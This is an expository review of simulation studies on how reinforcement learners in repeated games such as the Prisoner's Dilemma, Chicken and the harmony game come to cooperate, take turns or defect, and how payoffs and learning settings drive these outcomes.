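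The sum fits the overall pattern better than it fits the details. With ε-greedy exploration, a third of plays were unequal at d = 0.75, even though mutual cooperation still had the higher total. At d = 1, all three outcomes total 4, so a learner that maximized only the total would not favor any of them, yet the pairs cooperated in only 13% to 17% of plays. Kimbrough and Lu varied d in steps of 0.25, so it is uncertain exactly where play changes, but the point seems to lie slightly below 1.

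Rescaling one player's payoffs would be a better-controlled test. At d = 0.5, multiplying all of the row player's payoffs by 4 would make the total 10 for mutual cooperation and 10.5 for the outcome where the row player defects and its partner gives way. Selfish ε-greedy learners whose estimates started at zero would play as before, with mutual cooperation in about 93% of plays, while learners that followed the sum would move to the unequal outcome. None of the eight games includes such a rescaling.

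A later paper, *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), sets R = 1 and P = 0 and varies the two private gains, T − R and P − S, independently between 0 and 1. T + S therefore never exceeds 2, so no unequal outcome has a higher total than mutual cooperation.

### What the averages in Chicken hide

At d = 1.5 the row player earned an average of 2.51 a round, almost exactly the 2.5 it would get by taking turns with its partner. But the players may not have taken turns, because the row player would earn the same average across 100 runs if it always defected in half of them and always gave way in the other half.

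To find out what individual pairs were doing, Kimbrough and Lu ran another 100 trials with softmax exploration at d = 1:

| Pattern of play | Runs |
|---|---|
| Settled on one fixed outcome | 76 |
| Cycled through both unequal outcomes and mutual cooperation | 13 |
| Alternated strictly between the two unequal outcomes | 10 |
| No obvious pattern | 1 |

The 76 include runs that settled on mutual cooperation, but Kimbrough and Lu do not report how many. If these trials resembled the main runs at d = 1, only about nine did, and in roughly two-thirds of all runs one player always gave way, getting 1 a round while its partner got 3.

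All the regular patterns give the pair a total of 4 a round, but the worse-off player averages 2 under alternation, the three-outcome cycle and mutual cooperation, and only 1 when the same player always gives way. An evaluator who cared about the worse-off player would therefore judge most of these runs poor, even though the pairs obtained nearly the highest possible total.

In Chicken, unlike in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a fixed division of roles is not evidence that learners follow the sum of payoffs, because the player that gives way would get 0 instead of 1 if it stopped giving way. Kimbrough and Lu contrast their result with earlier experiments on people, most of whom soon learned to alternate. At d = 1, alternating gives each player no more than mutual cooperation would, so the learners in these trials have little incentive to find it. Later studies use games in which alternating gives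 higher payoffs.

### When the incentives change but the highest total stays put

Kimbrough and Lu used two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both have R = 3, S = 0 and T = 3 + d, but mutual defection pays each player 3 − d in one and d in the other. Mutual cooperation has the highest total, 6, at every value of d they tried. The number of plays in which both players cooperated nevertheless varied enormously:

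| d | P = 3 − d, softmax | P = 3 − d, ε-greedy | P = d, softmax | P = d, ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 3 | 9,334 | 9,422 |
| 1 | 1 | 52 | 7,537 | 5,691 |
| 1.5 | 3,119 | 1,136 | 7,818 | 1,181 |
| 1.75 | 4,252 | 1,776 | 4,685 | 2 |
| 2 | 789 | 3,526 | 1,820 | 97 |
| 2.95 | 539 | 544 | 0 | 2 |

The game with P = 3 − d is harder to reconcile with learners following the sum of payoffs. Mutual defection earns the pair 2d less per round than mutual cooperation, a gap of 0.1 at d = 0.05 and 5.9 at d = 2.95. Learners that followed the sum would therefore have more reason to cooperate as d grows. Yet with softmax exploration, the row player's earnings fell from 97% to 48% of what constant mutual cooperation would have given it. It earned 97% at d = 0.05 even though the pairs defected together in 98% of plays, because mutual defection there gives each player 2.95, almost as much as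 mutual cooperation.

The players' own payoffs partly explain this pattern. When d is 0.05, a player loses 2.95 by cooperating against a defector and can gain only 0.05 a round from establishing mutual cooperation. As d increases, that loss shrinks, the gain grows, and cooperation rises. But the gain from defecting against a cooperator also grows, reaching 2.95 at d = 2.95. A player facing a defector then gets 0.05 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, a difference that a noisy learner can easily miss. At this value of d, about half of all plays were unequal, and the row player got 87% of its total payoff from rounds in which it exploited its partner.

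Kimbrough and Lu point out that these earnings were still far above what constant mutual defection would have brought. At d = 2.95, the row player earned 14,410 over the 10,000 plays, compared with 500 if both players had always defected. This is a fair point about total earnings, but most of them came from plays in which only one player defected, and both cooperated in only 5% of plays.

In the game with P = d, the decline in cooperation is less informative. The private gains from defecting, T − R and P − S, both equal d, so selfish learners have more reason to defect as d rises. But the total from mutual defection also approaches the total from mutual cooperation, reaching 5.9 compared with 6 at d = 2.95, so a learner that followed the sum only roughly might stop cooperating too.

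The Stag Hunt doesn't have this weakness. Mutual cooperation gives each player 5, a lone cooperator gets 0, a lone defector gets 3, and mutual defection gives each player d. Even at d = 3, the pair gets 4 less per round from mutual defection than from mutual cooperation. As d rose from 0 to 3, mutual cooperation fell from 97% of plays to 35% with softmax exploration, and from 94% to 53% with the ε-greedy rule. In a single round, cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the partner cooperates with a probability above d/(2 + d), which rises from 0 to 0.6 over this range. The learners moved towards defection, the safer action, as it became more rewarding to them individually, although the highest total payoff stayed at 10.

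Battle of the Sexes gives an even cleaner comparison. The players want to choose the same action but disagree about which one. If both choose C they get (d, 3 − d), if both choose D they get (3 − d, d), and if they fail to match they get nothing. Either match gives a total of 3, so changing d does not change the available totals. At d = 0.5, softmax pairs failed to match in under 3% of plays, which is close to what exploration alone would produce. At d = 0, they failed to match in 46%. In 4,477 of the 10,000 plays at d = 0, the row player chose D and the column player chose C, each keeping to the action that could give it 3. A player that gives way at d = 0 gets nothing, just as it would from a mismatch, so it gains nothing by giving way.

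The two Prisoner's Dilemmas are the same game at d = 1.5, where P = 1.5 in both, so their results there should match. The ε-greedy results agree closely, at 1,136 and 1,181 plays of mutual cooperation, but the softmax results are 3,119 and 7,818. With 100 runs in each batch, that difference is far too large to be due to chance, and Kimbrough and Lu do not explain it. They say the two exploration methods essentially agree, which is roughly true of Chicken but not of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The softmax figures for the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore deserve less trust than the others, though cooperation collapses at high d under both methods.

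### A bonus that depends on the other player

Three asymmetric games bring in the kind of bonus that cannot affect a memoryless learner's comparison of its own actions. Kimbrough and Lu call one of them Game #48:

| Outcome | Row player gets | Column player gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Only the row player chooses C | 0.3 + d | 0.1 | 0.4 + d |
| Only the column player chooses C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
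| Both choose D | 0.2 + d | 0.3 + d | 0.5 + 2d |

C and D do not have their usual meanings here, since the total payoff is highest when both players choose D. The row player gets 0.1 more from C whatever the column player does. It receives d whenever the column player chooses D, so d does not affect its choice in a single round. The column player receives d only if both choose D, so d does affect its choice.

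At d = 0 the pairs chose C together in 98% of plays, although choosing D together has the higher total, 0.5 compared with 0.4. The extra 0.1 would all go to the column player. The row player would get 0.2 either way and could always earn 0.1 more by switching back to C. As d rose, the pairs moved to D, choosing it together in about 91% of plays at d = 0.5 under both exploration methods.

The highest total stayed in the same place throughout, so its position cannot explain this shift, but memory can. Suppose that the pair is choosing D, the row player switches to C to gain 0.1, and the column player responds by choosing C in the next round. The row player then gets 0.2 instead of 0.2 + d. With a discount factor of 0.95, one round of this response lowers its discounted return by 0.95d, which exceeds the gain of 0.1 once d is above about 0.105. The ε-greedy pairs chose D together in 2 plays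 at d = 0, 6,139 at d = 0.1 and 8,284 at d = 0.2. The softmax pairs changed a little later, reaching 1,480 plays at d = 0.15 and 6,029 at d = 0.2. The calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes a particular response by the column player, but the shift occurs close to the value of d at which switching to C stops being in the row player's long-run interest.

In the other two asymmetric games, choosing C together and choosing D together have equal totals at d = 0, and D has the higher total for every d above 0. The row player's one-round incentives again don't change with d. In Game #47, softmax pairs still chose C together in 89% of plays at d = 0.2, although the total was 0.5 for C and 0.9 for D. They moved to D only at larger values of d.

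### Pareto or Nash?

Kimbrough and Lu summarize their findings as "It's not Nash that drives the results of repeated play, it's Pareto." They use "Pareto optimal" to mean having the highest total payoff, which is narrower than the usual sense. In Chicken with d below 2, mutual cooperation and both unequal outcomes are all Pareto optimal in the usual sense, because moving between them always makes someone worse off. Pareto optimality in that sense therefore cannot explain why play moved from one to another. Above d = 1, the outcomes the pairs reached had the highest total and were also Nash equilibria of the single round.

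The part of the slogan about Nash is more defensible if it refers only to single rounds. The learners cooperated in 93% of plays in one Prisoner's Dilemma at d = 0.05, where the only single-round equilibrium is mutual defection. But repeating the game creates many more equilibria. The folk theorems of game theory show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself, as long as they punish departures from it. Kimbrough and Lu acknowledge this and reply that so many equilibria predict very little. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proves that reinforcement learners with finite memory can learn a wide range of these equilibria. An outcome can therefore have the highest total and also be an equilibrium of the repeated game, so learners reaching it is not evidence for Pareto over Nash.

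Other experiments contradict the claim that learners generally reach the better outcome. In *Learned Collusion* (2023), two ordinary Q-learners spent 60% of the time at a low-price Nash outcome and only about 5% at a particular pair of higher prices that would have paid both more. One learner sometimes came to prefer a higher price, but this made the low price more attractive to the other, and they rarely preferred higher prices at the same time.

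Learning settings can also affect play. Kimbrough and Lu report that their results were robust to changes in the learning rate and discount factor, but *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which those two settings determine whether the players reach high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) finds something similar on a road network where all drivers end up worse off when each takes their own best route. Its learners have one learning rate for their own experience and another for feedback from other drivers, and changing these rates changed the outcome even though the highest total payoff stayed the same. When the first rate was high and the second low, the learners cycled between routes and did better on average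 than at the Nash equilibrium. When the rates were reversed, they ended up at the equilibrium with low payoffs.

In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) offer an alternative to the slogan for learners much like Kimbrough and Lu's, which remember one round and never stop exploring. They use each player's own payoffs and learning settings to calculate how easily random fluctuations would dislodge a pair from cooperation or from defection. This predicts fairly accurately whether the pair will spend more time cooperating or defecting.

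## Do selfish learners discover turn-taking when it beats mutual cooperation?

Only 10 of Kimbrough and Lu's 100 Chicken pairs alternated strictly, in a game where alternating offered no gain over mutual cooperation. When T + S exceeds 2R, selfish learners have a reason to take turns, but they may not find the pattern, because one player has to accept a worse payoff first and the other has to do the same in the next round.

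### Learning by small improvements

McAvoy and colleagues studied players with memory-one strategies, meaning they remember only the last round. Each strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Turn-taking depends mainly on the two probabilities that apply after only one player has cooperated. If both players always defect after cooperating alone and always cooperate after defecting alone, they will alternate as soon as one of them cooperates and the other doesn't.

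Both players start with random strategies. At each step, a selfish learner tries changing one of its probabilities by up to 0.1 and keeps the change only if it raises its own average payoff against its partner's current strategy. A run ends when neither player has accepted a change for 10,000 steps. The game continues after each round with a probability of 0.999, so later rounds strongly affect each player's payoff.

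Unlike ordinary reinforcement learners, the players compare expected payoffs without any noise and never try something that looks worse. The model therefore shows clearly where self-interest leads when players improve by small steps, but only in the absence of exploration.

McAvoy and colleagues contrast selfish learning with a rule they call fairness-mediated team learning. A player using this rule, a team learner for short, considers the payoffs of both players. With probability ω, it accepts a change only if the change raises the pair's total payoff. Otherwise, it accepts a change only if the change brings the two payoffs closer together. The probability is

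ω = exp(−gap² / 2σ²)

where the gap is the difference between the two players' payoffs and σ sets how much inequality the player tolerates. With σ = 1, a team learner always pursues the total when payoffs are equal, does so 61% of the time when the gap is 1, and only 14% of the time when the gap is 2. McAvoy and colleagues tuned σ for each game, but they report similar results with a single value of 0.25 across their main examples.

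### Cooperating and still missing the highest total

The first critical game is the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = −1, T = 9 and P = 0. Taking turns gives each player an average of 4, while mutual cooperation gives each 3. Two selfish learners typically failed to cooperate at all. Only 5% of these pairs came close to the highest total, compared with over 99% of pairs with one selfish learner and one team learner.

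Selfish learning gets stuck when both players always defect, because no small change by either player alone raises that player's payoff. If one starts to cooperate occasionally, it gets −1 instead of 0 in those rounds, and its partner keeps defecting. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) cites several studies of the standard game in which other learners, including some that use gradients, also tended to end up not cooperating.

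In this Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish learners miss both cooperation and the highest total, so the result looks like the familiar failure to cooperate. The second critical game, a harmony game with R = 1, S = 2, T = 0.5 and P = 0, separates the two failures. Over 99% of selfish pairs settled on mutual cooperation, which paid 1 each, although taking turns would have paid 1.25 each. When one partner was a team learner, over 99% of pairs reached 1.25.

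The selfish pairs cooperated almost without exception, so a count of cooperative actions would give them a nearly perfect score, but they earned only 80% of the available total. Difficulty in cooperating therefore cannot explain the result. Either player alone could have raised the total from 2 to 2.5 by defecting while its partner cooperated. A learner that followed the total would have made this change, but a selfish learner rejects it because it raises the partner's payoff from 1 to 2 and lowers the defector's from 1 to 0.5.

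The selfish learners also missed a higher payoff for themselves by failing to find turn-taking, which self-interest could have sustained. Suppose that a pair is already taking turns, and that any missed turn would return both players to mutual cooperation for good. A player whose turn it is to defect gets 0.5 now and 2 in the next round by defecting, or 1 in each round by cooperating. Keeping to the pattern is better for any γ above 0.5, and these players' effective γ is 0.999. McAvoy and colleagues note that in all their examples, two selfish players could also sustain the payoffs that two team learners eventually reach.

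The comparison also includes a version of Chicken and the hero game. In the hero game, both players prefer either unequal outcome to mutual cooperation but disagree about which is better. In all four games, the unequal outcomes have the highest total payoff.

| Game | R, S, T, P | Average from taking turns | Selfish pairs reaching the highest total | Selfish pairs with equal payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
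| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, −1, 9, 0 | 4 | 5% | over 99% |
| Harmony game | 1, 2, 0.5, 0 | 1.25 | under 1% | over 99% |
| Chicken | 3, 0, 9, −1 | 4.5 | over 99% | 22% |
| Hero game | 1, 3, 2, 0 | 2.5 | over 99% | 32% |

With one team learner in the pair, all of these percentages are above 99%.

The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken in this table differ only in that the values of S and P are swapped. In both games the unequal outcomes have the highest total, followed by mutual cooperation and then mutual defection. But a player facing a defector loses 1 by cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma and gains 1 by cooperating in Chicken. With that change, the share of selfish pairs reaching the highest total rises from 5% to over 99%. The unequal outcomes' lead over mutual cooperation also grows, from 2 to 3, but learners that followed the total would have moved to the unequal outcomes in both games.

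Even in Chicken, most selfish pairs settled into fixed roles instead of taking turns. Fixed roles give the same total payoff as alternating but divide it unequally.

### How one partner can change the outcome

McAvoy and colleagues trace how a team learner leads a selfish partner out of mutual defection. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives its partner 2:

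1. Both players always defect. Their payoffs are equal, so the team learner pursues the total and begins to cooperate sometimes, at a cost to itself.
2. The selfish partner still does best by defecting, so it changes nothing and its payoff rises above the team learner's.
3. The gap makes the team learner favour changes that even out the payoffs, so it cooperates more selectively.
4. Eventually its strategy rewards cooperation enough that the selfish partner earns more by cooperating too.

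The same proposed changes, in the same order, would have had no effect on two selfish learners, because the first change lowers the payoff of the player who makes it.

The harmony game's payoffs allow a similar process. Suppose the team learner usually cooperates but defects in the round after its partner has defected alone. The selfish partner can then get 0.5 by defecting once and 2 in the next round, instead of 1 in each. It now earns more by taking turns, even though it still ignores the team learner's payoff.

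The team learner needs both of its aims. In the game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, a learner that pursued only the total payoff usually cooperated while its selfish partner exploited it. A learner that pursued only equality got equal payoffs, but often with a lot of defection. In games where taking turns is best, a learner that pursues only the total has no reason to prefer alternating to fixed roles. The team learner succeeds because it also has information about its partner's payoff, so these results are better evidence about the effect of adding that information than about what selfish learning can achieve.

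### A selfish rule that does find alternation

*How Individuals Learn to Take Turns* (Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues, 2005) had more success with learners that respond only to their own payoffs. It simulated two Prisoner's Dilemmas with R = 0, P = −200 and S = −300. When T was 100, taking turns would have given each player an average of −100, and the players learned to cooperate at the same time. When T was 500, taking turns gave each player an average of 100, and they learned to alternate. The paper reports one representative run of each game and not how often other runs succeeded, so we know that such learners can find either pattern, but not how reliably.

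Each learner has a fixed response to every outcome of the previous round. When an outcome recurs, the learner compares its average payoff since that outcome last occurred with its average over the last two rounds. If the first average is lower, it switches its response to that outcome. It also switches responses at random, with a probability of

0.25 × (best average − recent average) / (best average − worst average)

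or zero if this is negative. The best and worst averages are the highest and lowest payoffs per player that the pair can get, so the best average is half the highest total. For the two games, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Pattern of play | Random switching when T = 100 | Random switching when T = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 25% | 25% |
| Both cooperate | 0% | 8% |
| Taking turns | 12.5% | 0% |

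In each game, random switching stops at the pattern with the highest total and continues at the other two. The learners have to find that pattern through their own experience, but the experimenters set the payoff at which they stop switching. An ordinary selfish learner has no such target, so it could earn 0 from mutual cooperation indefinitely without any sign that 100 was available.

The two-round average also suits alternation, because it balances each player's good round against its bad one. A learner that considered only the last round would be dissatisfied whenever it had just received −300. Helbing and colleagues found that averaging over an odd number of rounds could make cooperation break down from time to time. Fixed roles do not last under this rule, because a player stuck at −300 would switch at random a third of the time when T is 500.

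Most of the paper concerns a game with the same payoff ordering as the harmony game. Two drivers each choose between a freeway and a side road. If both take the freeway they get 0, and if both take the side road they get −200. If they split up, the freeway driver gets 300 and the other gets −100. The freeway is always the better choice in a single round, but taking turns on it gives each driver an average of 100 per round. The simulated learners started out preferring the freeway and came to alternate, but only with some random switching.

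People often learned to take turns too. Of 24 pairs who played at least 300 rounds, 17 came to alternate persistently, sometimes only after 200 rounds or more. The experimenters had told them that everyone could average 100 points with "variable, situation-dependent decisions". This hint made people change routes 75% more often than in control experiments.

But these people may not have been learning selfishly. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people played 60 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma against a computer program without knowing what their opponent was. In two versions, a person earned a third of a cent for every cent that their cooperation brought the program. Full cooperation would have left the person well behind one program, called extortionate, but level with the other, called generous. Cooperation started at 31% against both programs, and by the last three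 rounds it was 85% against the generous one and 33% against the extortionate one. Each group had only 16 people, but the difference is large, and concern for their own earnings alone would not produce it. A similar concern about unequal payoffs could have helped the drivers to settle on taking turns.

### Measuring alternation

A pair's total payoff can be the same whether the players take turns or one of them always wins. Even the players' separate totals can fail to show whether they took turns. If one player wins 500 rounds in a row and the other wins the next 500, they finish with the same payoffs as a pair that alternated throughout. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) propose six measures that account for the order of events.

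They test these measures on a repeated race for a single resource. At each step, players either move closer or hold back. A player that arrives alone gets 100. If some but not all of the players arrive together, each gets a smaller reward, and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything. With two players, the main measure, called CALT, scores every pair of consecutive races and averages the scores:

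| Two consecutive races | Score |
|---|---|
| Each player wins one | 1 |
| The same player wins both | 0.25 |
| One win and one tie | 0.22 |
| Two ties | 0 |

The usual measures can rate a complete monopoly as perfect. If one player always wins, the pair still collects the full 100 in every race. The fairness measure that Papadopoulos and colleagues examine divides the smallest number of wins by the largest, but counts only players that have won at least once. When one of two players never wins, only the other is counted, so the ratio is 1.

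Two players that moved at random, without learning, collected 82% of the available reward, with a fairness ratio of 0.97 and a CALT score of 0.49. Two Q-learners scored only 0.32, which might have looked like partial coordination without the random baseline. With five players, the Q-learners scored 0.06 and random players 0.24, even though the lowest-earning Q-learner received 96% as much as the highest-earning one. During training, the Q-learners' CALT scores rose at first, then fell below the random level as they explored less.

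A low CALT score can mean either that players won in long streaks or that they kept colliding. Papadopoulos and colleagues used one set of learning settings and one family of games, and their two-player runs lasted only 1,000 races, so their results do not show that Q-learners in general do worse than chance. In their game, taking turns also gives no higher total than a monopoly. As in Kimbrough and Lu's Battle of the Sexes at d = 0, a player whose partner never gives way gets nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to give way.

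### What turn-taking requires

To take turns, players need some memory or another signal of whose turn it is. Remembering one round is enough for two players, but it does not ensure they will alternate. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave some of their Q-learners a record of who won the previous race, but this made almost no difference to the CALT scores with up to five players.

Q-learners can also get stuck in a pattern that is bad for both of them. *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game* (Komatsu, 2026) used payoffs of R = 3, T = 2, S = 1 and P = 0, so always cooperating gives the highest total. When the learners started by exploring heavily, both learned to always cooperate in all 1,000 runs. When they explored little and started with estimates that favoured cooperating only after mutual defection, 993 of 1,000 pairs kept that strategy. These pairs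 alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so each learner averaged 1.5 per round instead of 3.

Garrido-Merchán argues that in repeated games, what a learner can represent and how much it values the future matter at least as much as its learning rule. But the learning rule can still decide the outcome. In McAvoy and colleagues' harmony game, changing one player's rule while keeping memory and patience the same raised the share of pairs reaching the turn-taking payoffs from under 1% to over 99%.

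The players also need something to make them act differently. If two players follow the same deterministic memory-one strategy and have just made the same move, they will make the same move again, and can never begin to alternate. Random choices can separate them, but this may take a long time. Helbing and colleagues calculate that two players will first swap roles by chance after an average of

2 / (r₁ × r₂)

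rounds, where r₁ and r₂ are how often each player changes its action from one round to the next. If both change in 10% of rounds, the wait is 200 rounds, and if both change in 20%, it is 50. Their formula for larger groups gives about 1,700 rounds for four players who each change in 20% of rounds. One swap is often not enough, because the next player may not return the favour.

Finally, someone has to accept a short-term loss. McAvoy and colleagues measured how long it takes for this loss to be worthwhile by letting learning rules spread through a population according to the payoffs they earned. In the Prisoner's Dilemma where taking turns is best, selfish learning spread when players had only a few opportunities to revise their strategies. Team learning took over once the number of opportunities reached a threshold somewhat below 100. A selfish learner always earned at least as much as the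 team learner it was paired with, but selfish learners did badly when paired with each other.

Team learning had almost no long-run advantage in Chicken and the hero game, where selfish pairs already reached the highest total payoff through fixed roles. It made payoffs more equal, but this did not help it spread because the rules spread according to average payoffs.

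## What in the payoffs and the algorithm decides whether selfish learners cooperate?

Two selfish Q-learners playing the same Prisoner's Dilemma can end up cooperating or defecting, depending on how fast they learn, how they explore and their initial value estimates. None of these settings changes the total payoff of any outcome. The payoffs also matter, and for simple learners we can work out exactly which ones.

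### Learners without memory

In *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2021) derived a condition for the simplest kind of Q-learner, which keeps one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting, doesn't remember the previous round and gives no weight to the future. Each update therefore moves an estimate towards the latest payoff at the learning rate α. Dolgopolov studied where a pair of these learners spends nearly all its time as exploration becomes very rare.

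The learners settle at one of two resting points. In the first, both defect, valuing defection at P and cooperation at S. In the second, both cooperate, valuing cooperation at R and defection at P. A learner at the second point could get T by defecting, but its estimate for defection comes from when its partner was also defecting.

Two defecting players switch to cooperation only if both try it in the same round, because a lone cooperator gets S and its estimate of cooperation's value stays low. One player defecting is enough to start a move away from cooperation. Under the ε-greedy rule, both players experiment in the same round with probability roughly ε², while a single player does so with probability roughly ε. As ε shrinks, the pair therefore ends up defecting whatever the payoffs are.

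Softmax exploration can reverse this. The probability of choosing the action with the lower estimate is then roughly exp(−gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the two estimates. A player at mutual cooperation faces a gap of R − P. At mutual defection each player faces a gap of P − S, which shrinks every time they happen to cooperate together. The pair ends up cooperating if

2 × [(P − q₁) + (P − q₂) + …] < R − P

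where q₁, q₂ and so on are the estimates for cooperating before each joint trial. They start at S, and the sum stops once the estimate reaches P. With R = 4, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, the learning rate decides the outcome:

| | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before each joint trial | 0 | 0, 0.4, 0.76 |
| Estimate after the last trial | 2 | 1.08 |
| Left side of the condition | 2 | 3.68 |
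| Right side | 3 | 3 |
| Long-run outcome | Both cooperate | Both defect |

The fast learners need one lucky round, and the slow ones need three. In this game, the boundary is a learning rate of about 0.13. If P is more than a third of the way from S to R, no learning rate is high enough, because the first joint trial alone makes the left side too large. A single learner that is slow enough can also prevent cooperation.

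T does not appear in the condition, so raising it can change which outcome has the highest total without changing whether the learners cooperate. If T rises from 5 to 9, the unequal outcomes total 9 and mutual cooperation totals 8, but learners with α = 0.5 still end up cooperating. Learners can also defect when mutual cooperation has the highest total. Subtracting 2 from a player's payoff whenever its partner cooperates keeps the highest total at mutual cooperation and, as in the earlier invariance argument, leaves single-round incentives unchanged. But R falls to 2, which puts P halfway between S and R, so the learners now defect at every learning rate.

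The condition also differs from the usual one for patient players facing a partner that never forgives, γ > (T − R)/(T − P), which includes T but not S. Dolgopolov proves this result, but it describes only the very long run. If exploration is rare, a pair could take an enormous number of rounds to reach the outcome it predicts.

### From always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift

Learners that remember the previous round can reach a more stable kind of cooperation, in which a player loses by defecting. Bertrand and colleagues showed how this happens when a Q-learner plays against itself, with both players using the same table of estimates. Their first proof leaves out exploration, which makes the steps easy to follow.

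Suppose a learner plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, and a discount factor of 0.6. After mutual defection, it initially values defecting at 4 and cooperating at 3, and after mutual cooperation, it values defecting at 6 and cooperating at 5. It also prefers to defect after an unequal outcome, so it starts by always defecting.

1. Both players keep defecting, and the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls from 4 towards P/(1 − γ) = 2.5. When it drops below 3, the learner switches to cooperating after mutual defection.
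2. The players now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, a pattern called lose-shift. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 6 towards (P + γR)/(1 − γ²) = 4.375, which is what continued alternation is worth. When it drops below 5, the learner switches again.
3. The learner now cooperates whenever both players made the same move, which is win-stay, lose-shift. Both players cooperate in every round, and the estimate for doing so rises from 5 towards R/(1 − γ) = 7.5.

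The learner stops defecting because defecting yields less than it initially estimated, while its untested estimates for cooperating remain high. It does not learn that cooperation benefits its partner. If its estimate for cooperating after mutual defection had started at 2, it would have defected forever. If its estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation had started at 4, it would have stayed in the alternating pattern. When Bertrand and colleagues used starting values that violated their conditions, the runs did not reach win-stay, lose-shift. The payoffs were the same in every run, so differences in the total payoff cannot explain the result.

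The discount factor has to satisfy

γ > (T − R)/(R − P)

A player that defects against win-stay, lose-shift gains T − R immediately. In the next round both players defect, so the player loses R − P, and then both return to cooperation. In the example, where T is 4, deterring this defection requires a discount factor above 0.5. If T were 5, the threshold would be 1, so no discount factor below 1 would be enough.

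This condition limits what we can learn about welfare from the theorem. The condition can hold only if 2R > T + P, and since P > S, that means 2R > T + S. Mutual cooperation therefore has the highest total payoff in every Prisoner's Dilemma where win-stay, lose-shift can last. Self-play also rules out rescaling only one player's payoffs, because both players share the same estimates.

Bertrand and colleagues proved that, with exploration, the learners reach a cooperative strategy with high probability if the learning and exploration rates are small enough. However, they count lose-shift as cooperative, even though two players using it cooperate only half the time. They also ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each combination of settings. Cooperation was more common at lower learning and exploration rates and disappeared at an exploration rate of 0.2.

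Slow learning thus helps these learners cooperate, although it prevents cooperation in Dolgopolov's model. Dolgopolov's learners start with a low estimate of the value of cooperating and need a few lucky rounds to raise it, which is easier when each update is large. The learners here start with high estimates, and small updates keep occasional exploratory moves from lowering them too far.

A neural network trained by Q-learning followed a similar path. Bertrand and colleagues first trained it against a random player for 500 iterations, which taught it to always defect, and then had it play against itself while its exploration rate fell from 50% to 1%. It reached win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations. Their proofs depend on self-play, but they cite simulations in which two separate learners also cooperated most of the time.

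### Changing the reward and the discount factor

In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested how well the payoffs and the discount factor predict whether separate Q-learners cooperate. They fixed S = 12, P = 25 and T = 50, and combined three values of R with four discount factors. In each of the 12 treatments, they trained 1,000 pairs of learners with one round of memory and a learning rate of 0.15. Exploration faded during training, which usually ended when neither learner had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds. They then measured cooperation over 1,000 rounds without further learning.

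The researchers compared the learners with people playing the same games in a laboratory, where the discount factor was the probability that the game would continue for another round. They recruited 240 people for four of the treatments and used data from earlier experiments for the rest.

An earlier version of the paper, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, includes a measure of how risky cooperation is. Suppose a player has to choose between always defecting and grim trigger, the strategy that never forgives a defection. It believes that its partner has chosen one of the same two strategies. Against a partner that always defects, grim trigger loses P − S once. Against another grim trigger, it gains (R − P)/(1 − γ) − (T − P) in total. It is therefore worth choosing only if the partner is also using it with a probability of at least

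loss / (loss + gain)

With R = 40 and γ = 0.75, the loss is 13 and the gain is 35, so the required probability is 0.27. When there is no gain, the measure is set at 1. The table lists the treatments from the riskiest to the safest:

| R | Discount factor | Required probability | Q-learners' cooperation | People's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0% | 8% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0% | 19% |
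| 40 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0% | 21% |
| 48 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 3% | 45% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.4% | 60% |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 9% | 36% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 31% | 68% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 38% | 52% |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 39% | 80% |
| 48 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 66% | 89% |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 55% | 83% |
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 60% | 88% |

The measure uses only a player's own payoffs and discount factor, and it ranks the Q-learners' cooperation rates almost correctly. The total payoff ranks them much less accurately. With R = 48, mutual cooperation always totals 96 and an unequal outcome 62, yet cooperation ranges from 3% to 66% as the discount factor changes.

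The effect of R is less informative, because a higher R raises both the total from mutual cooperation and each player's own reward for it. Kasberger and colleagues considered only values of R above 31, so 2R always exceeded T + S. With R = 30, the game would still have been a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the two players together would have earned 62 a round by taking turns defecting and only 60 by both cooperating.

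### A strategy that serves neither the group nor the player

With R = 48, cooperation fell from 66% to 60% when the discount factor rose from 0.90 to 0.95. Kasberger and colleagues attribute this to the strategies the Q-learners learned. The most common strategy in both treatments was the lose-shift strategy from Bertrand and colleagues' second step, which cooperates only after mutual defection. Its share rose from 56% to 64% with the higher discount factor.

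Two players using this strategy average 36.5 a round, while constant cooperation would give each of them 48. The strategy also isn't the best response to itself, because after mutual defection a player facing it gets 50 by defecting and 48 by cooperating, and both players defect in the next round either way. The learners therefore maximise neither the total nor their own payoff given what their partner does.

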